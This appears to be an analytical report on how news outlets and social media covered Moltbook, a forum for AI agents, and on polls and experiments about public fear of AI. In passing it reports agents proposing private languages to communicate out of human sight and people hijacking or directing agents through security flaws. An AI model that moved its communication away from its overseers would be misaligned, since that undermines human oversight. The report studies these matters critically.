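Of the five reports with no caveat about authorship, all but Small's included something to calm readers. Gwilliam called the manifesto "edgy AI fanfiction". The New York Post quoted Ethan Mollick, who thought it would be hard to tell "real" material from "AI roleplaying personas". The Standard mentioned role-playing in its last sentence, but warned that it might lead to harmful shared beliefs. Davidson wrote that the bots were not "plotting anything", which contradicted the article's headline about extinction.

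A reader who learns from these remarks that bots imitate science fiction may stop fearing an uprising, but will still believe that a bot, acting on its own, wrote a manifesto for human extinction. The Express Tribune returned to the subject in *Moltbook Mirror* and offered readers a choice between a "Roleplay" theory and a "Skynet prophecy". In both, the author is an agent, which leaves out the possibility that a prankster with an access key wrote the text.

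Part of the problem was that reporters described Moltbook by repeating its rule against human participation, which nothing enforced. The New York Post began with "Humans have left the chat", and The Economist told readers "No humans allowed". Even 404 Media, in the report that revealed how anyone could take control of an agent, introduced the site as a place where agents interact "independently of human control". Readers who take the rule as a description of what happens on the site have no reason to ask who wrote a post. Huamani also repeated the rule, but gave the exception in the same sentence.

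### From the New York Post to other sites

The New York Post published its report on 31 January with the words "some bots plot humanity's downfall" in the headline. It described the manifesto as one of the most popular posts on the site and said the bots were "ready to delete humanity". Two days later, Gwilliam cited the Post as his source for the manifesto's popularity.

Small's item in Entrepreneur was three paragraphs long and did not name the Post, but its mistakes suggest where the material came from. In The Express Tribune and The Standard, the manifesto calls the age of humans a nightmare "that we will end now". The Post and Small both left out "we". Both also listed Anthropic, which is a company, among the language models that power the agents. In reporting the remark about the singularity, Small called Bill Lee a co-founder of "BitGro", a misspelling of BitGo that also appears in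 Axios. Two reporters might well pick the same post from the site independently, but they would be unlikely to make the same errors. Small may have copied from the Post and Axios directly or from another report that had done so.

Small left out Yampolskiy's explanation that havoc can occur without malice or a plan, and Mollick's remark about role-play, both of which the Post had quoted. Small also wrote that the agents talk "without humans monitoring what they say". In fact, anyone could read the forum, and the story had spread because people were reading it and taking screenshots.

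The number of plotters also grew in the coverage. One account posted the manifesto, but the Post wrote "some bots" in its headline. Gwilliam's text is about one bot called "evil", but his headline is about "'Evil' AI bots". Entrepreneur's headline attributed the plotting to the AI bots that now have their own social network, and Small put their number at 1.5 million. Brown, who was criticising the coverage, quoted the Post's headline as "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", without "some". Newspapers often use different headlines on the page and on social media, so Brown may have quoted a real version.

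Gwilliam's retelling usefully added other agents' replies to the manifesto, which the Post had not reported. One argued that humans "literally walked so we could run", and another accused the manifesto's author of "roleplaying as a terminator just to feel relevant".

A second chain began with another tabloid, The Sun. We Got This Covered cited The Sun for the manifesto and reported "more than 111,380 upvotes from other AI agents". A flaw let one agent vote many times, and far fewer than 100,000 agents had ever posted or commented, but readers would take the figure to mean that more than 100,000 agents had approved of a call to kill everyone.

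Scores on other posts show that upvotes were a poor measure of agents' approval. Docs.rs' *aidaemon 0.2.1*, the documentation for software that connects to Moltbook, includes a saved copy of a post advertising a tool that summarises documents. That post has 988,163 upvotes and three downvotes, which is almost nine times as many upvotes as the post about human extinction.

Hints of this appeared at the time. The Express Tribune pointed out that the manifesto had tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion beneath it. Astral Codex Ten noted that eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging, also campaigned against other agents that upvoted automatically. De Marzo and colleagues later found that upvotes and discussion size do not rise together on Moltbook the way they do on human forums.

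We Got This Covered said in its last paragraph that the posts might be "humans posting through the backend". It contrasted this with "fully self-aware agents acting independently", as if there were no other possibilities, but the bookkeeper's agent posts on a timer and fits neither description.

Some reports got basic facts about the site wrong. The Standard named Peter Steinberger as Moltbook's creator and gave Clawdbot and OpenClaw as its former names, confusing the forum with the software that most of its agents run on. It also described all 1.5 million registered agents as "active". Roya News reported notable posts "in recent weeks", although the site was five days old.

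Roya News wrongly reported that Moltbook hosted over a million human users, perhaps confusing onlookers with members. Its readers would have pictured a forum where people and bots mixed openly, which Moltbook's rules did not allow. They would therefore have been less surprised than New York Post readers to learn that a human had written something there.

### Facebook's chatbots in 2017

Reporters had made a similar story out of an AI experiment nine years earlier. Kahn revisited the case of the bots that Facebook and Georgia Tech had trained to bargain, whose language drifted away from ordinary English. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Another publication called the language a "creepy preview of our potential future". Many reports suggested that Facebook had ended the experiment because it was afraid of what the bots were doing.

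Kahn writes that this was untrue. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand didn't help with that, so they changed the settings and continued. The work later produced results about how AI can learn negotiating tactics.

Dhruv Batra, one of those researchers, told Kahn that watching the reaction to Moltbook was like seeing the "same movie play out over and over again". He said people wanted to find intention and agency in things that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that this "tells us more about ourselves than the bots".

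Batra also thought the earlier coverage might have contributed to the later posts. Language models learn from text that includes the many articles about Facebook's bots and their secret language. When a Moltbook agent proposes a secret language, it may be drawing on those articles, and reporters then write new ones about the proposal. Batra called this "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, later models will learn from the 2026 articles too, and their agents will have more such stories to imitate.

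The parallel with 2017 is good but incomplete. Nobody doubted then that bots had written the odd sentences. The mistake was about why the researchers had stepped in, and they could correct it because they knew what they had done. On Moltbook, the uncertainty was about who had written the posts, and no one could resolve it by giving an interview. Batra said it was not clear how much prompting lay behind particular posts. His explanation about people reading minds into machines applies only to posts that machines wrote. If a marketer typed the post, readers who sensed an intention behind it were right, but they attributed it to a machine instead of the marketer.

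Batra also has a stake in how people see agents, since he co-founded Yutori, a start-up that builds them. But he said there was "no way" he would put OpenClaw on a personal device.

### Whether the corrections lasted

By mid-February, reporters could find Stewart's check of the screenshots, demonstrations by Wiz and others that people could post as agents, and the first version of Li's study, which called the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven". Some outlets gave such findings prominence. The Washington Post wrote of "human puppeteers putting on an AI-powered show", as quoted in Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't*. WBUR published its account of people steering and inflating the bots on 17 February.

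Other reports continued to treat the agents as acting on their own. On 11 February Becher (2026), in *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild*, described agents letting loose "without any human supervision", though the article's summary says OpenClaw is unsafe. A day later the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Bonus* (2026), a page introducing a podcast episode, quoted the manifesto and described threads in which bots "plot our destruction". The doubters it mentions question whether AI has become sentient, not who wrote the posts. It adds that even sceptics saw a profound technological leap, but Muldowney and colleagues had called the whole thing hype.

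News outlets retold the story when Meta bought the site in March. TechCrunch corrected the earlier account in its headline, which attributed Moltbook's fame to "fake posts". eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots* explained that security flaws had reportedly made it easy for humans to impersonate agents, and that much of the fear came from such impersonation.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) introduced Moltbook as a site where agents post and vote while their human creators "sit on the sidelines and watch". Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an AP report, began by describing a network "built exclusively for artificial intelligence agents". AP had qualified the same description in February with a joke about hijackers.

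French outlets also repeated the premise that the agents acted on their own. Le Monde Informatique's *Quand les agents IA échappent au contrôle* ("When AI agents escape control") describes bots that publish and vote autonomously. As late as 6 November 2026, Atlantico's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin de nous* introduced Moltbook as a place where thousands of agents publish and debate "sans intervention humaine" (without human intervention), and asked whether people would become mere spectators of future platforms.

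Bloomberg and Atlantico presented Moltbook as a curiosity or a sign of where the internet is going, and their introductions didn't mention a plot against humanity. The idea that no humans were involved had lasted, however. It had made the threats seem frightening in January, and it would make the next threatening posts seem frightening too.

Some corrections also went beyond the evidence. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that several viral moments, including a call for a secret language, were "staged by human users exploiting those vulnerabilities". Investigators had linked such posts to people who marketed messaging apps, and had separately shown that the site was open to impostors, but they had not shown that anyone used a security flaw to write those posts. An owner could have told an agent to promote the product.

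The Washington Post's evidence on hostile posts has a similar weakness. It reported that the Network Contagion Research Institute had found some of the posts "traceable to human users". Every agent is supposed to have a human owner, so tracing a post to a person does not establish that the person wrote it. TechCrunch's phrase "fake posts" describes the screenshot of a post that never existed better than it describes the purge manifesto, whose author nobody has identified.

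A reader who followed the story through headlines could therefore have gone from believing that bots wrote everything to believing that people did.

### The editors' best defence

An editor could reply that the posts were newsworthy regardless of who wrote them. The manifesto was on the site and called for human extinction. Musk, Karpathy and other prominent people reacted to what agents were posting, and their reactions were worth reporting even if they had misread it. Newspapers report anonymous threats before the police know who sent them, and on 31 January nobody could have told a reporter who was behind the account called "evil".

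This is a good defence of reporting the episode at all, and of reporting it quickly. How far it covers a particular headline depends on the wording. The three ways a post could come about, from the earlier examples, give a simple test:

| Wording | Agent on its schedule | Agent told what to write | Person posing as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A post calls for human extinction" | True | True | True |
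| "An AI agent calls for human extinction" | True | True, but omits the person | False |
| "AI agents are plotting against humans" | Not shown | False | False |

An editor who doesn't know which column applies can safely use the first wording but risks an error with the second. The third goes beyond the evidence even if an agent wrote the manifesto entirely on its own, because only one account posted it.

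The defence also requires someone to have checked that the post exists. Reporters who relied on the three viral screenshots about private communication could not claim that the posts existed without checking, because one screenshot showed a post that was not on Moltbook.

By this test, Fortune's editors could defend the part of their headline about alarm in the tech world, but not the part about a plot. Lack of space is a weak excuse, since Live Science fitted a caveat into seven words of its headline. Live Science's choice of "hoax" was not ideal either, because none of the people it quoted used that word, and Stewart had said only that a lot of the material was fake.

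## How many people on social media were alarmed

News outlets reported a public panic almost as readily as they reported a plot. Quartz wrote about "the panic it generated", Fortune put "Moltbook hysteria" in the headline of Kahn's article, and even Brown, who thought the fears were unfounded, called them a "panic narrative". Some people were certainly alarmed, but none of these writers said how many, and the alarm they quoted came from a small number of accounts on X.

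### The same few posts

The best-known alarmed remark by an ordinary user is "We're COOKED", which accompanied screenshots of agents discussing a private language. Brown credited it to an account called @eeelistar. The Daily Wire quoted it too, and Quartz used what seems to be the same post, from "one X user", to show how people "predictably lost it". The three articles were therefore probably quoting the same person. It is also hard to tell how serious the remark was, because "cooked" is slang for doomed but people also say it about things like a difficult exam.

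thinc.blog (2026) collected other posts from the first weekend. "This is the first time I'm a little scared…" wrote Matthew Berman on 31 January, adding that people needed to watch the material in the post. This is a plain statement of fear, though a mild one. The day before, an account called Vibecoding Explained had announced that the bots were "going rogue" and wanted privacy from humans, and had offered a "full breakdown". An account that explains AI tools attracts more viewers if the tools sound dangerous, so its words are weaker evidence that anyone was afraid.

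People also used the language of horror about things they were enjoying. *Moltbook: Snapshots of a metaphorical firework* (2026), on the blog Making Science Public, quotes Peter Saddington, a blogger who built a personal version of Moltbook and told his readers he was "terrified of my abomination".

Making Science Public found that Skynet was the most common science-fiction comparison, ahead of the television series *Black Mirror* and the novel *Accelerando*. The post is a personal selection, and its author used Claude to find some of the examples, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Comparisons with Skynet also didn't always express fear. Karpathy used the word while saying he did not really know that a Skynet was coming, and others used it to mock people who thought one was.

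Moltbook's own account on X also used the fear of agents talking in secret as publicity for the site. On 1 February it posted that the agents might start communicating "where you can't see so we have a bit more privacy", with a lobster emoji, as Engadget shows. According to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, Schlicht said his agent ran the account.

A Reddit user quoted by Creative Bloq suspected that some of the alarm on X was also staged. The user described a man who tells his bot to post a strategy for enslaving humanity, shares the result on X as if he were shocked, and gets more likes than ever before. The user did not name anyone who had done this, but it would have been easy to do, and readers could not have distinguished the pretended shock from real shock.

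### Jokes and demonstrations

Parodies appeared almost as soon as the site did. Making Science Public noticed that there was no "honeymoon period" in which people simply admired Moltbook before others mocked it. On Bluesky, a rival to X, users joked that a network of bots talking to each other already existed and was called LinkedIn. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, recorded how widely several popular posts on X had spread:

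| Post on X | Date | Likes | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer tells a model to pretend to be alive, then is horrified when it says it is | 31 January | 61,000 in two days | 920,500 |
| Screenshot of bicep's complaint about the 47-page PDF | 30 January | 31,000 in three days | 2.1 million |
| A person in a lobster costume "trying to join Moltbook as a human" | 30 January | 19,000 in three days | 560,300 |
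| Agents add a test that requires 10,000 clicks in under a second | 30 January | 12,000 in three days | Not given |

Al Sweigart posted the joke about the programmer in December 2025, before Moltbook existed, and the X user @lcamtuf later shared it with the caption "Moltbook debate in a nutshell". The repost got about twice as many likes as the PDF complaint, with fewer than half as many views. Many people evidently enjoyed laughing at those who took the Moltbook posts seriously.

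These figures can't show that jokers outnumbered worriers, because Know Your Meme collects jokes and has no reason to record how many people liked "We're COOKED". They do show that people who weren't panicking could spread a report of panic. On 1 February a user of Reddit's OpenAI forum asked why everyone was so worried about "plausible sounding text flying back and forth", and got more than 570 upvotes in a day. The user believed there was a panic, and perhaps many of the upvoters did too, but they were hardly panicking themselves.

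The number of likes on a post doesn't show how many people were alarmed by it. Know Your Meme treats the post about 10,000 clicks as a joke, while Platformer lists it among popular posts about Moltbook that "turned out to be fake", along with one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Both descriptions fit. Some of the 12,000 people who liked the post presumably saw the joke, and others may have thought that bots really were locking humans out.

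Other users tried to show how easily a person could produce a threat. On 31 January the software engineer @0xCygaar pointed out that owners could tell an agent exactly what to post, and guaranteed that most of the top posts were "humans pretending to be AI". The next day @KookCapitalLLC shared screenshots showing how they had directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The Daily Dot reported both posts in *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*, and concluded that Moltbook was "kind of" real.

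One staged post could not prove @KookCapitalLLC's conclusion that "everything on moltbook is fake". The Daily Dot rightly called such claims about the whole site unverifiable. The stunt also added another threat to the forum, and visitors who had not seen the explanation on X could take it at face value.

Some people who heard that the posts were fake then made much more extreme claims. In a post full of laughter, one user wrote that Moltbook had been "just a farm in India writing everything" to sell a cryptocurrency. This may have been another joke, but anyone who believed it had replaced one unsupported story with another.

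9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* pointed readers to a community note on a viral X post about Moltbook, so at least some people who saw the claim on X also saw a correction. X users write and rate these notes, and one appears under a post when enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Anyone who read the post before the note appeared, or saw a cropped screenshot of it elsewhere, could have missed the correction.

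### What YouScan counted

YouScan, which sells social media monitoring software, appears to have made the only broad measurement of people's reactions. Zhydkova (2026), in an article for the company, reports that it tracked over 500,000 mentions of Moltbook and classed 87% as neutral, 10% as negative and 2.6% as positive. Mentions peaked at 50,000 on 31 January.

The article first appeared on 13 February, and YouScan updated it on 6 March. It does not give the count's start and end dates, list the networks covered or explain how the software assigned its labels. It ends with an invitation to request a demonstration of the product. YouScan had a commercial reason to present a surprising result, and Zhydkova says the findings completely contradict the hype. But the marketers it was selling to would have been just as interested in a panic, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to favour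 a calm result.

A more serious problem is that YouScan's sample, which Zhydkova calls "half a million human conversations", includes almost 65,000 news articles and 145,000 promotional mentions. About 53,000 more were questions and reviews, and the remaining 263,250 were classed as word of mouth. News articles and advertisements are usually written in an even or cheerful tone, so they probably raised the neutral share.

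The four groups add up to about 526,000 mentions, which suggests that they don't overlap. If 10% of that total was negative, there were about 52,600 negative mentions. Even if all of those were word of mouth, only about a fifth of word-of-mouth mentions would be negative. By YouScan's labels, negative posts were therefore a minority among ordinary users too.

Zhydkova also reports that negative mentions were very rare until 31 January, when news of the exposed database broke, then rose to 10–15% and stayed there. She concludes that the security failure changed the mood, which is plausible, but the timing alone can't separate it from other possible causes. Screenshots of the purge manifesto were circulating that same day, and the New York Post published its report about bots plotting humanity's downfall. Over the next two days people also learned that some of the viral posts were fake, which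 could have made them angry or scornful.

The low figure before 31 January is more informative. "We're COOKED" and Bill Ackman's "This is frightening" both date from 30 January, when the proposals for a private language were already spreading. Either such reactions were a tiny part of the conversation that day, or the software classed many of them as neutral.

Zhydkova gives less evidence for her comparison between countries. The United States accounted for 163,280 mentions, about six times as many as Japan, which came second with 26,700. She describes Americans as anxious and polarised and people elsewhere as more practical, with less "existential dread", but gives no sentiment figures for any country. She also writes that the US was "absolutely losing its mind", which is hard to reconcile with a sample that was 87% neutral.

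### Why tone is a poor measure of fear

Sentiment software usually sorts text by tone. It may look for words that people tend to use when they are pleased or upset, or use a model trained on examples that people have labelled. A negative label means the text sounds unfavourable, but doesn't show what the writer objects to. Posts by someone who fears extinction, someone who thinks the site is a scam and someone whose email address has leaked could all get the same label.

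Sarcasm makes alarm harder to measure. Ben Lovejoy argued in 9to5Mac that there was probably no uprising, then ended his article by welcoming "our Mac mini-powered AI overlords", which is literally a positive remark about machines taking power. The user who posted about the supposed farm in India mixed laughter with an accusation of fraud, so software could reasonably label the post positive or negative.

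Frightened people can also write posts that are counted as neutral. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example is badly frightened by the manifesto and shares a screenshot of it with the words "AI agents posted this today". The text is neutral, and only the image is frightening. YouScan analysed images separately and put 49% in a group for polarised opinions, 47% in one for cryptocurrency hype, 43% in one for explanations and 10% in one for security warnings. The percentages add up to more than 100, so an image could belong to several groups. None of the groups was for threats against humans or fear of a revolt.

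A better study would sort posts by what people thought was happening. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, did something like this for AI in general. They used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by meaning, read the most typical texts in each group, and interviewed 57 AI professionals about the subjects that emerged. This let them identify ways of interpreting AI, such as seeing it as a tool or as a humanlike mind. The same approach could separate posts that treated Moltbook as a revolt from those that treated it as a fraud or a security failure. Their own data end in 2024 and don't cover Moltbook.

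No academic study appears to have measured what people wrote about Moltbook on X, Reddit or YouTube. Researchers have concentrated on the agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), for example, includes a sentiment analysis of posts on Moltbook itself.

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents in July and August and surveyed 53, but did not study onlookers. Curiosity was a common reason for joining, and all 11 interviewees described some wish to explore. These owners had kept their agents running for weeks, and eight of the 11 had a background in technology. The sample would not have included anyone whom the January screenshots had frightened away from AI agents.

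### Seeing, repeating and believing

The best evidence is on how many people saw something about Moltbook. SmarterX reports that Karpathy's post calling it "takeoff-adjacent" drew 14 million views, about four times as many as the three jokes with known view counts combined. A view means the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. IBTimes UK reported that Moltbook had more than a million visitors within days. The story also appeared in print. On 3 February, the free British commuter newspaper Metro filled its front page with a story about bots that moaned about humans and wanted to delete them.

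Much of the attention on X came from people who already followed AI. SmarterX describes Moltbook as dominating "AI circles" there for days, and SmarterX's Paul Roetzer said, "It was my entire feed at one point." Someone with a feed like that could easily conclude that everybody was talking about Moltbook, even though people who used X to follow football might not have seen it.

YouScan counted all mentions of Moltbook, so its figure shows that many people passed the story on, but not how many were alarmed. A joke about lobsters, a warning about passwords and a cryptocurrency advertisement each counted as much as a claim that the bots were plotting. Nobody has published a count of the posts that made that claim. An IBTimes UK article about rising fears illustrated the mood with a viral comment about agents that compared a change of language model to waking up in a different body. The commenter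 sounded amazed and did not mention any danger.

Counting posts can't show how many people believed the claim. Suppose 100 people saw the manifesto and ten posted about it: four made jokes, three asked whether it was real, two warned about security and one was frightened. If 20 of the 90 who posted nothing were also frightened, only one post in ten would express fear, but 21 of the 100 people would feel it. Other invented numbers could just as easily make the share of fearful posts higher than the share of frightened people.

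The evidence of sincere alarm comes from individuals. Berman said he was a little scared and Bryan Johnson called the manifesto terrifying, and there is no particular reason to doubt either of them. Neither said that a revolt had begun. Thousands of less visible people may have felt the same or worse, but a few dramatic posts and a large number of views are not enough to show that the public panicked.

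## Whether the coverage changed how people see AI risk

Only one experiment appears to have tested whether reading about a site like Moltbook makes people more afraid of AI. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an online study of 170 people in the United States, run soon after Moltbook opened, when participants were still fairly unfamiliar with such sites. Each person read one randomly assigned short article, either about social media for AI agents or about people-centred uses of AI. Participants then rated how far they saw AI as an existential threat, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or its control over its future, and reported how anxious AI made them in general.

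People who had read about AI-only sites saw AI as a greater threat than those who had not. Most of the difference came from heavy users of AI tools, and general anxiety followed a similar pattern.

The two groups were randomly assigned, so they are unlikely to have differed much before reading, and the articles probably caused the gap. It is harder to tell how large the effect is or which of the two articles produced it.

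### What 170 people can show

A study with 85 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, and will often miss a smaller one. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, 0.43 standard deviations is a gap of 0.43 points between the groups' averages.

Small studies that detect a small effect tend to exaggerate it. With groups of 85, a difference must be at least about 0.30 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the article's true effect was 0.20 standard deviations, about one such study in four would find a significant increase in fear, and each of those would overestimate the effect by at least 50%.

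The finding about heavy users is less certain than the main result. If half the participants were heavy users, each group contained only about 42 of them. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the article's effect would have to be about 0.86 standard deviations larger for heavy users than for light users. That is twice the effect size needed for the main comparison.

The finding could still be right. In a June 2025 poll (YouGov, 2025), 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. People who think well of AI have more room to lower their opinion of it, but they may also have been more receptive to a pleasant article about its uses.

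The second article is a problem for the whole study because it may have reassured people. If it did, the gap would appear even if the article about AI-only sites had frightened no one. A third group that read nothing, or read about something unrelated, would have separated the two effects.

The researchers started from a theory, called Computers Are Social Actors, that people respond to machines in some of the ways they respond to other people. They also conclude that the public worries about AI's social structure as well as its technical abilities, but their comparison can't fully support this. One article was about agents talking to each other and the other was about AI serving people, so the articles differed in more than social structure. An article about a single capable agent working alone would have been a better comparison.

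It is also unclear how far the result applies to the Moltbook headlines, because participants read about the idea of AI-only social media, which is much milder than a manifesto for human extinction. Such a manifesto might frighten people more, or it might seem so absurd that they stop taking the subject seriously.

The abstract describes these platforms as places where agents interact "without direct human involvement" and mentions no group that was told people might be writing the posts. If the article used the same description, its readers were in much the same position as readers of news reports that repeated Moltbook's rule against human participation. The study can't show whether a caveat about who wrote the posts would have changed readers' reactions. The abstract also mentions no later survey, so it is unclear whether the added fear lasted for hours or months.

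### Larger experiments with frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested the effects of frightening AI news on far more people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

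Participants in the main groups saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, and another only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

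The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The control group had read nothing, so the difference cannot be due to a reassuring article lowering that group's ratings. This makes it more plausible that the AI-only article did frighten some of its readers.

The effect was smaller on a finer scale. In the third experiment, people also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 6% for the rise on the five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the rise on the five-point scale was still significant, but the one on the ten-point scale was not.

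The question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person might give a high rating to something AI could do but probably wouldn't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

### Whether fear of catastrophe displaces other worries

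Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less worried about AI's present harms. Some writers made a similar claim about Moltbook, that talk of an uprising distracted people from the security problem. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and was no longer significant after adjustment.

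One result hinted that the warnings distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. This result was probably chance, because it narrowly missed significance after adjustment and the larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction.

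Gilardi summed up the results in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* by saying people were "much more worried about present risks". People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, and AI as more capable of causing those harms, but they rated the two about equally on how much they would matter.

These results count against the idea that reports of plotting bots made readers worry less about security. They don't settle it, because the present harms in the study were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not stolen passwords. People may also be able to hold two worries at once in a survey but read only one article about Moltbook. If that article was about a robot revolt and left out the exposed database, they would not have known to worry about the database.

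Stories of AI catastrophe could also distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, accepts that the Zurich results weigh against a simple version of the claim that such stories distract individuals. It leaves open whether they affect which problems regulators take up or where research money goes. For example, a legislator who read the purge manifesto might remain just as worried about password security but still hold a hearing on killer robots.

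### Plot and wording

Many headlines gave the agents human intentions by describing them as plotting. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether humanlike wording changes opinions. From January to May 2026, a final sample of 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages of articles.

The researchers made two versions of each article, with the same facts but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to opinions on almost everything the researchers measured, including the danger of losing control of AI.

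Headlines about plots may still have changed how people see AI risk. Hou and colleagues changed the style and kept the content the same, whereas reporting a plot adds a factual claim. Their results suggest that replacing "thinks" with "computes" would have little effect, but they don't show what would happen if an editor took out the plot.

In a stronger test of content in the same study, one group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not.

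Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That result is less certain because the questions about testing, unlike the question about society, were different before and after the reading. The later questions might have drawn more sceptical answers even if nobody had changed their mind.

The result closest to the fear of an uprising was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed, for example, that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Even after people read several pages about catastrophe, their answers did not clearly show either a change or no change. These questions also differed before and after the reading, and the study had only 97 people, so it could have missed an effect.

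All these participants read more carefully than most people read the news. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Someone who glimpsed "total human extinction" on X might have forgotten it within minutes.

### Polls before and after Moltbook

If the coverage greatly increased fear of AI across the country, polls should show a rise between January and the spring. The polls must have asked the same question to be comparable, because a small change in wording can alter the answers. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A difference between that figure and a later one for AI alone would not show that opinion had changed, because the questions were different.

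YouGov has asked more than once whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, which is close to what the manifesto called for. The first figures on extinction come from YouGov (2023). The last two rows are from YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *AI* (2026), one from before Moltbook opened on 28 January and one from after.

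| YouGov poll | Expect negative effects on society | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| December 2024 | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| April 2025 | 41% | – |
| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| 8–10 January 2026 | 49% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 46% | 45% |

The share who expected negative effects fell by three points between January and April, while the share who expected positive effects rose from 26% to 31%. Each poll has a margin of error of just under four points, so a change of less than about five points could plausibly be due to chance. The fall is well below that threshold and the rise is roughly at it. Neither change suggests that the public had become more frightened.

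January may have been an unusually negative baseline. Much of that month's survey was about uses of AI such as making "undressed" images of children, which 90% of people wanted to forbid. If news about such images had already turned people against AI, the polls can't rule out that opinion would have recovered by April without Moltbook.

Concern about extinction was two points higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, again within the margin of error, and a point lower than in 2023. It had risen by six points in three months in the spring of 2025, long before any agent posted on Moltbook. Even this comparison is imperfect, because YouGov asked the question third of three in 2023 but near the end of a long survey in 2026, after people had been thinking about deepfakes, surveillance and conscious machines.

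Pew Research Center (2026) has also long asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. It had jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, but there was no similar jump in the year of Moltbook. Pew did find that concern was still rising among adults under 30.

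In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey on 17 to 23 February, about three weeks after Moltbook opened, less than 0.5% of Americans named AI agents as the first type of AI they thought of. Chatbots came first with 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. If the Moltbook story had deeply changed how the public sees AI, more people would probably have mentioned agents, though people could have read about Moltbook and still thought of ChatGPT first.

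The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. Both surveys came after Moltbook, so comparing them could help show whether a fear faded, but not whether the coverage caused that fear.

### What else moved opinion

Someone looking for a Moltbook effect could easily find one in the polls of Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked identical questions in April 2025 and March 2026:

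| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

These changes are large, but they took place over 11 months, and Moltbook had been open for less than two of them. YouGov's figures suggest that much of the decline in opinion came early, since the share of its respondents who expected AI to harm society had already reached 47% by June 2025. The two companies asked different questions, so the timing may not match exactly.

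The subjects of the questions also suggest that Moltbook did not cause the change. The largest rise was on a question about jobs, and a manifesto about killing all humans gives people no particular reason to expect fewer jobs. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a survey of voters from 5 to 18 February, mentions that AI-related layoffs had been in the news, and 58% of its respondents said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years earlier. In YouGov's polls, the share of employed people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry rose from 31% in June 2025 to 41% in April 2026, though it had been 48% in August 2024.

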